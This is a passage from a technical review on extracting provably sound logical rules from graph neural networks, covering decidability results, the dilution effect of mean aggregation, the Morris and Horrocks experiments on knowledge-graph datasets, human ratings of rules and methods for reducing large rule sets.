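Truncated ReLU helps because it makes an exact logical description possible. Benedikt, Lu and Tan (2024), in *Decidability of Graph Neural Networks via Logical Characterizations*, use a logic that can compare weighted counts. In this logic, a single formula describes the A-and-B network:

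2 × (neighbours labelled A) − (neighbours labelled B) ≥ 2

No finite set of ordinary rules can do this. For networks with truncated ReLU and no readout, Benedikt and colleagues translate the whole network into formulas in a richer rule language, and an algorithm can then check these formulas. Such rules can therefore be both exact and verifiable, although the check may take far too long for a large network.

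Real computers use numbers of limited precision, which also makes checking decidable. Chernobrovkin and colleagues found that 8-bit weights usually changed accuracy by no more than one percentage point, so the restriction is realistic. They also limit the number of nodes in a counterexample to make checking easier. Finding a counterexample is then NP-complete, like many scheduling problems that software often solves in practice. They present their prototype as a starting point and an illustration of how hard the problem still is.

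The available tools mostly address narrower questions. *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (2026) describes verification as mature for neural networks in general but newer for GNNs. One method it lists converted a GNN that schedules computing jobs into an ordinary neural network so that existing tools could be applied. When Sälzer and Lange surveyed the field in 2022, almost all research on verifying GNNs was about whether a prediction stays the same after a limited number of changes to one graph. A similar check could be useful for rules. For a given loan applicant, it might prove that the rules and the network still agree after any two changes to the applicant's records. Such a proof would cover many graphs outside the training data, including those relevant to an applicant who asks what would change the decision.

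### What a user can claim

Suppose a chemist fits rules to a network using molecules with up to 40 atoms and finds 95% agreement on a random test set. The chemist can claim that level of agreement, within sampling error, for similar molecules from the same source. The result does not support any claim about molecules with 100 atoms, even if the network remains accurate on them. To extend the claim, the chemist should run the rules and the network on a random sample of the larger molecules and report the new agreement separately, with the range of sizes. Checking whether the rules are true of the larger molecules, and not only whether they match the network, also requires labels.

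If the network labels nodes, the user can be more precise by reporting how many of the new nodes have patterns that occurred in the earlier tests. A claim about all graphs, or all graphs with a limited number of neighbours, requires a proof. A long search that finds no counterexample is useful evidence, but its value depends on which counterexamples the search could have found. The results with Edge Transformers show that one search can find no counterexample for a network and the next search can find one.

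Users can also keep checking the rules while using them, by running them alongside the network and withholding the explanation whenever the two disagree. This would catch many failures on unfamiliar graphs, but not all. In the molecule example, a rule based on sulphur gives the same answer as a network that relies on bromine for half of the new molecules, and the rule's explanation is wrong for those too.

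## Whether provably sound rules are informative and readable

A person may learn little from a provably sound rule, because it can be trivial, too long to follow, or one of thousands. Much of the evidence comes from Morris and Horrocks, who studied networks with mean aggregation and non-negative weights. Mean aggregation is a common default, but earlier work on sound rules for GNNs had covered only max and sum aggregation.

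### What averaging does to rules

The network that labels a node when at least half of its neighbours have the label U has a single layer. This layer ignores the node's own vector, averages the neighbours' values for U and compares the average with a threshold of 0.5. A node with five neighbours scores 0.6 and gets the label if three of them have U, but scores 0.4 and doesn't get it if only two do.

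First-order logic cannot state the condition "at least half of the neighbours are labelled" because a formula of fixed length can only count up to some limit. If the limit is 100, the formula cannot distinguish a node with 200 labelled and 200 unlabelled neighbours from one with 200 and 201, but the network labels only the first. The condition is short and exact in English, so the obstacle is the rule language rather than the complexity of the network.

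Morris and Horrocks therefore looked for rules that are sound but not necessarily complete. They started with rule bodies built from labels, "and", "or" and "at least n neighbours satisfy φ". They proved that any sound rule of this kind follows from much simpler sound rules, whose conditions can cover the node's own labels and the existence of a neighbour along some relation, but not any property of that neighbour.

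To prove this, suppose that the rule "x has at least three friends who defaulted → reject x" is sound for a mean network. Take an applicant with three such friends and add m friends about whom the data contain nothing else. The rule still applies, so the network must reject the applicant for every m. But the share of defaulters among the friends is 3/(3 + m), which is 3% when m is 97 and approaches zero as m grows. The applicant's score therefore approaches that of someone with a single friend about whom nothing is known. Since the applicant's score never falls below the rejection threshold, its limit can't be below the threshold either, and the network must reject that person too. The rule "x has a friend → reject x" is therefore also sound.

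This argument assumes that the activation functions are continuous and that a node is labelled when its score equals or exceeds the threshold. If the score had to exceed the threshold, the small network above would, with a threshold of 0, label every node that has a U-neighbour, however diluted that neighbour's contribution. This exception arises only when the threshold exactly equals the limit, so it is probably rare in trained networks.

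Schönherr and Lutz (2025) found a related limit in *Logical Characterizations of GNNs with Mean Aggregation*. If a continuous mean network matches a first-order formula exactly, it also matches a formula in a small fragment called alternation-free modal logic. Morris and Horrocks point out that this result doesn't include a method for constructing the formula.

### Testing a rule on one graph

The remaining rules are simple enough that one small graph is enough to test each rule. The graph has a node a with the labels in the rule's body, a node b with no labels, and an edge from a to b for every relation in the body. If the network predicts the head for a, the rule is sound.

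As an example, suppose a two-layer network predicts who is a professor. Its first layer gives every student the value 1 and everyone else 0.5. Its second layer computes

score(x) = 0.4 × (1 if x is staff, otherwise 0) + 0.8 × (average value of the people x advises)

and predicts Professor(x) if the score is at least 0.75.

| Rule | Test graph | Score of a | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff(x) ∧ advises(x, y) → Professor(x) | Staff(a), advises(a, b) | 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8 | Yes |
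| advises(x, y) → Professor(x) | advises(a, b) | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 | No |

One graph is enough because no neighbour could give a lower score than b. Nobody's value is below 0.5, so the average over any group of advisees is at least 0.5, and a staff member who advises anyone scores at least 0.8.

The rule advises(x, y) ∧ Student(y) → Professor(x) looks reasonable but is unsound. The network predicts Professor for someone who advises one student and nobody else, but adding an advisee without a label lowers the average to 0.75 and the score to 0.6, which removes the prediction. This can happen even when the added advisee is a student, if the label is missing from the knowledge graph.

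The number of simple rules is finite, although it grows exponentially with the number of predicates. With 11 relations and four kinds of edge, the WordNet datasets allow 2¹⁵ bodies for each of 11 heads, or 360,448 rules. Morris and Horrocks checked them all, but on Freebase they could check only rules with at most one condition.

### What the sound rules revealed

The table gives averages over five trained networks per dataset and excludes rules that follow from shorter ones. The last three datasets contain planted rules.

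| Dataset | Test accuracy (%) | Sound rules with an empty body | Other sound rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUBM | 91.5 | 2 | 11.6 |
| Freebase | 71.8 | 29 | 136 |
| NELL | 93.4 | 0 | 1 |
| WordNet | 95.5 | 0 | 0 |
| WN-hier | 99.8 | 0 | 22.6 |
| WN-sym | 100 | 0 | 0.4 |
| WN-hier_nmhier | 71.6 | 0 | 53.6 |

The LUBM rule "Everything is a publication" has an empty body. Under a similar rule from Freebase, any two entities that occur together in a fact are siblings. Some longer rules are no better. Under one from LUBM, anything that is both a department and an undergraduate student, and that advises someone, is a full professor. This rule is sound but will never apply to sensible data.

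Morris and Horrocks see such rules as a reason to extract rules, since good test accuracy had hidden the errors. Because the rules are sound, the errors must come from the networks. Morris and Horrocks also found errors that are easier to overlook. Some networks had learned the sensible rule that research assistants are graduate students, but also that all graduate students are research assistants.

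The same results also support a more pessimistic reading. On WordNet, a complete search found no sound rules of this kind, so such rules explain nothing about how the networks reach 95.5% accuracy. On WN-hier_nmhier, the networks have the most sound rules of any WordNet dataset and the lowest accuracy. Both readings seem right, since sound rules are good evidence of particular faults but can be a very poor summary of a model. Morris and Horrocks suggest that maximum or sum networks may be preferable when users need provable soundness.

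The result on WN-sym needs more caution. Its planted rules have the form R(x, y) → R(y, x), and all of them were sound for non-negative sum networks. Mean networks had almost no sound rules, which Morris and Horrocks find especially concerning. They explain that sound rules for mean networks can only combine relations of the same pair in the same order, as in R(x, y) ∧ S(x, y) → T(x, y). Hierarchy rules fit this form, but symmetry rules don't, because the pair-node encoding stores R(x, y) as a label on a neighbour of the node for (y, x).

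This conclusion seems too strong for the link predictor as a whole. Diluting that neighbour's value requires a pair with many reverses, but in any graph that encodes a dataset each pair has exactly one, so the average is just that neighbour's value. A mean network that copies labels from the reverse pair therefore obeys the symmetry rule on every dataset, although it can break the rule if the inner network is given a graph that encodes no dataset. The low count may reflect the test more than what the networks learned, which would also fit their perfect accuracy.

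### Explaining one prediction

To explain single predictions, Morris and Horrocks add upper limits on the number of neighbours. An explanation lists the node's labels, describes its neighbours along each relation, and continues outwards for as many steps as the network has layers. At each step it adds that there are no further neighbours. For someone outside the staff who advises one student, the professor network gives

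advises(x, y) ∧ Student(y) ∧ "x advises nobody else" → Professor(x)

The last condition prevents dilution and makes the rule sound.

These rules can be very narrow. One rule is that x is a university if it granted an undergraduate degree to exactly one person, who is a graduate student with exactly one publication. The explanation for another university was that it had granted someone an undergraduate degree, which is much closer to what a reader would want.

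Morris and Horrocks got shorter explanations by first trying a simple rule built from the node's labels and, if necessary, the relations along which it has neighbours. On LUBM this reduced the average from 25 conditions to 11. The typical explanation is probably much shorter still, so a median would be more informative. Simple rules explained all but 22 of 1,990 correct predictions on average, but one of the remaining explanations, for a single department, had 1,914 conditions. If the simple rules had two conditions each, the other 22 explanations would have to average about 800 conditions for the overall average to be 11.

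A short explanation can also be circular. One rule derives that x is a university from the facts that x is a university and has granted a degree. This happens because the method includes all the node's labels in the rule's conditions, even the label it is meant to explain.

Morris and Horrocks describe two further ways to improve a rule while keeping it provably sound. One is to delete a label, or all of a node's edges along one relation, and run the network again. If the network still makes the prediction, the shorter rule is sound. The other is to raise the limit on the number of neighbours. Suppose someone outside the staff advises nine students. With one unlabelled advisee added, the score is 0.8 × 9.5/10 = 0.76, so the limit can rise to ten. With two added, the score is about 0.73, so the limit can't rise to eleven.

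### What people think of the rules

Researchers have rarely asked people to judge rules from graph models, and the larger studies mostly concern rules mined from data. *Is Multi-Hop Reasoning Really Explainable?* (Lv, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports ratings for 15,458 chain rules from a knowledge graph based on Wikidata. Annotators marked up to ten real cases of each rule as reasonable (1), partially reasonable (0.5) or unreasonable (0). The average score was 0.216, even though the study included only rules with an AnyBURL confidence of at least 0.01. One rule that scored 0 derives that a film's cast includes the producer's spouse, which is sometimes true, but the marriage doesn't explain the casting.

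Lv and colleagues then used the ratings to score several systems by the best path each found for a test fact. Neural-LP's paths scored 0.804, but it found paths for only 10.2% of the facts. AnyBURL found paths for 98.9%, with an average score of 0.384. Even picking the best-rated path in the graph for every fact gave only 0.634, which means that many true facts have no path that people find a reasonable explanation.

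Ratings were higher in *Rule2Text* (Shirvani-Mahdavi and Li, 2025), where three trained annotators rated how logical rules were on a scale from 1 to 3. The average was 2.36 for 100 rules from FB15k-237 and 2.58 for 100 rules from two larger Freebase graphs. These were the rules that reproduced the largest share of the known facts for their relation, so they aren't typical.

The study also used language models to translate the rules into English, since relation names such as "/american_football/player_rushing_statistics/team" are hard to read. The best model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 4.67 out of 5 for correctness. It did slightly better on rules with two atoms (4.80) than on those with three (4.61).

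Both studies measured whether a rule makes sense rather than whether it describes a model. Annotators would presumably give "everything is a publication" the lowest score, although it is one of the most useful things to know about the LUBM networks. Selecting only highly rated rules would therefore hide the network faults that sound rules can reveal.

Studies of GNN explanations have often asked which format or tool people prefer:

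- In the GnnXemplar survey, 45 of the 60 participants chose text more often than subgraphs. On one question, Armgaan and colleagues deliberately used a small, simple subgraph, and the preference for text fell to 36 against 24, which could be chance.
- *PaGE-Link* (2023) reports 340 judgements on 100 predicted links. In 78.79% of them, people chose PaGE-Link's paths over the explanations of two other tools. The question was why the model made the prediction, but respondents saw only the link and the three explanations, so they could judge plausibility but not whether an explanation matched the model.
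- The evaluation in *GraphXAIN* (2024) had 20 participants, all of them researchers or practitioners in machine learning or data science.
- In *From Nodes to Narratives* (2025), the authors themselves served as the expert judges, on ten tasks.

Kumar-Singh and Polleti (2024), in *LinkLogic*, observe that researchers have generally evaluated link-prediction explanations with anecdotes or time-consuming user research. A better experiment would give people a rule set and some new graphs and ask them to predict the network's output. Varying the number and length of the rules would show when they become too many or too long for people to use.

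### Thousands of rules

A person can check one rule in seconds but can't keep thousands in mind. Patil, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Circuits for Knowledge Graph Completion with Reduced Rule Sets*, note that a single prediction may need only a few rules, while covering a whole dataset often takes tens of thousands. They learned which rules work well together and matched their baseline's best performance with 70% to 96% fewer rules. Their smallest sets kept 91% of that performance. *Rule Induction in Knowledge Graphs Using Linear Programming* (2021) also reports that selecting a compact subset of existing rules often maintains accuracy.

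Much depends on how one selects the rules. Eiter and colleagues kept 1% of AnyBURL's rules for FB15k-237, which is still about 60,000. They compared selection by support, the number of training facts a rule reproduces, with selection by a version of confidence designed for incomplete data:

| Rules kept | Queries whose answer some rule derives | MRR on those queries | MRR on all queries |
|---|---|---|---|
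| 1%, by support | 89.0% | 0.331 | 0.295 |
| 1%, by confidence | 15.1% | 0.606 | 0.092 |

The full set had an MRR of 0.332. A reader who asks for the most reliable rules therefore gets rules that rarely apply, and may think too highly of the system. Giving each relation its own share of the list raised the MRR from 0.200 to 0.258 with about 5,300 rules.

Some rules can be removed with little loss because they repeat others. *Scalable and interpretable rule-based link prediction for large heterogeneous knowledge graphs* (2020) calls two rules directly redundant if replacing constants with variables makes them identical. For example, the rule "x has a contact with flu → x has flu" is an instance of the general rule about contacts and illnesses. The general rule makes the specific one superfluous if both are read as Datalog. But when rules have confidences, removing the specific one can lose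 information, because flu may spread more easily than the average illness. In *Building Rule Hierarchies for Efficient Logical Rule Learning from Knowledge Graphs* (2020), removing 15% of the rules as redundant on one Freebase dataset lowered MRR by 0.01.

### What a shorter version loses

Removing whole rules from a set without negation can make the set less complete but not less sound. Readers can allow for this if they know what share of the model's predictions the remaining rules cover. Otherwise, they may assume that the rules cover all of them.

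Removing a condition from a rule is riskier. In the explanation from the professor network, an editor would probably cut "x advises nobody else" first, since it seems to have nothing to do with being a professor, but the rule is unsound without it. A shortened rule needs a new test on the network, even if the longer one was proved sound.

Giving a complicated pattern a single name can also shorten rules, as readers of GLGExplainer's formulas must do for its clusters. Shirvani-Mahdavi and Li describe how naming from examples can go wrong. A language model had to infer from three random examples what kind of entity a variable in a sports rule stood for. All three came from tennis, so it answered "tennis player", although the rule covers professional athletes in general. A cluster's name can be too narrow in the same way, and a proof about the formula doesn't show that the name is accurate.
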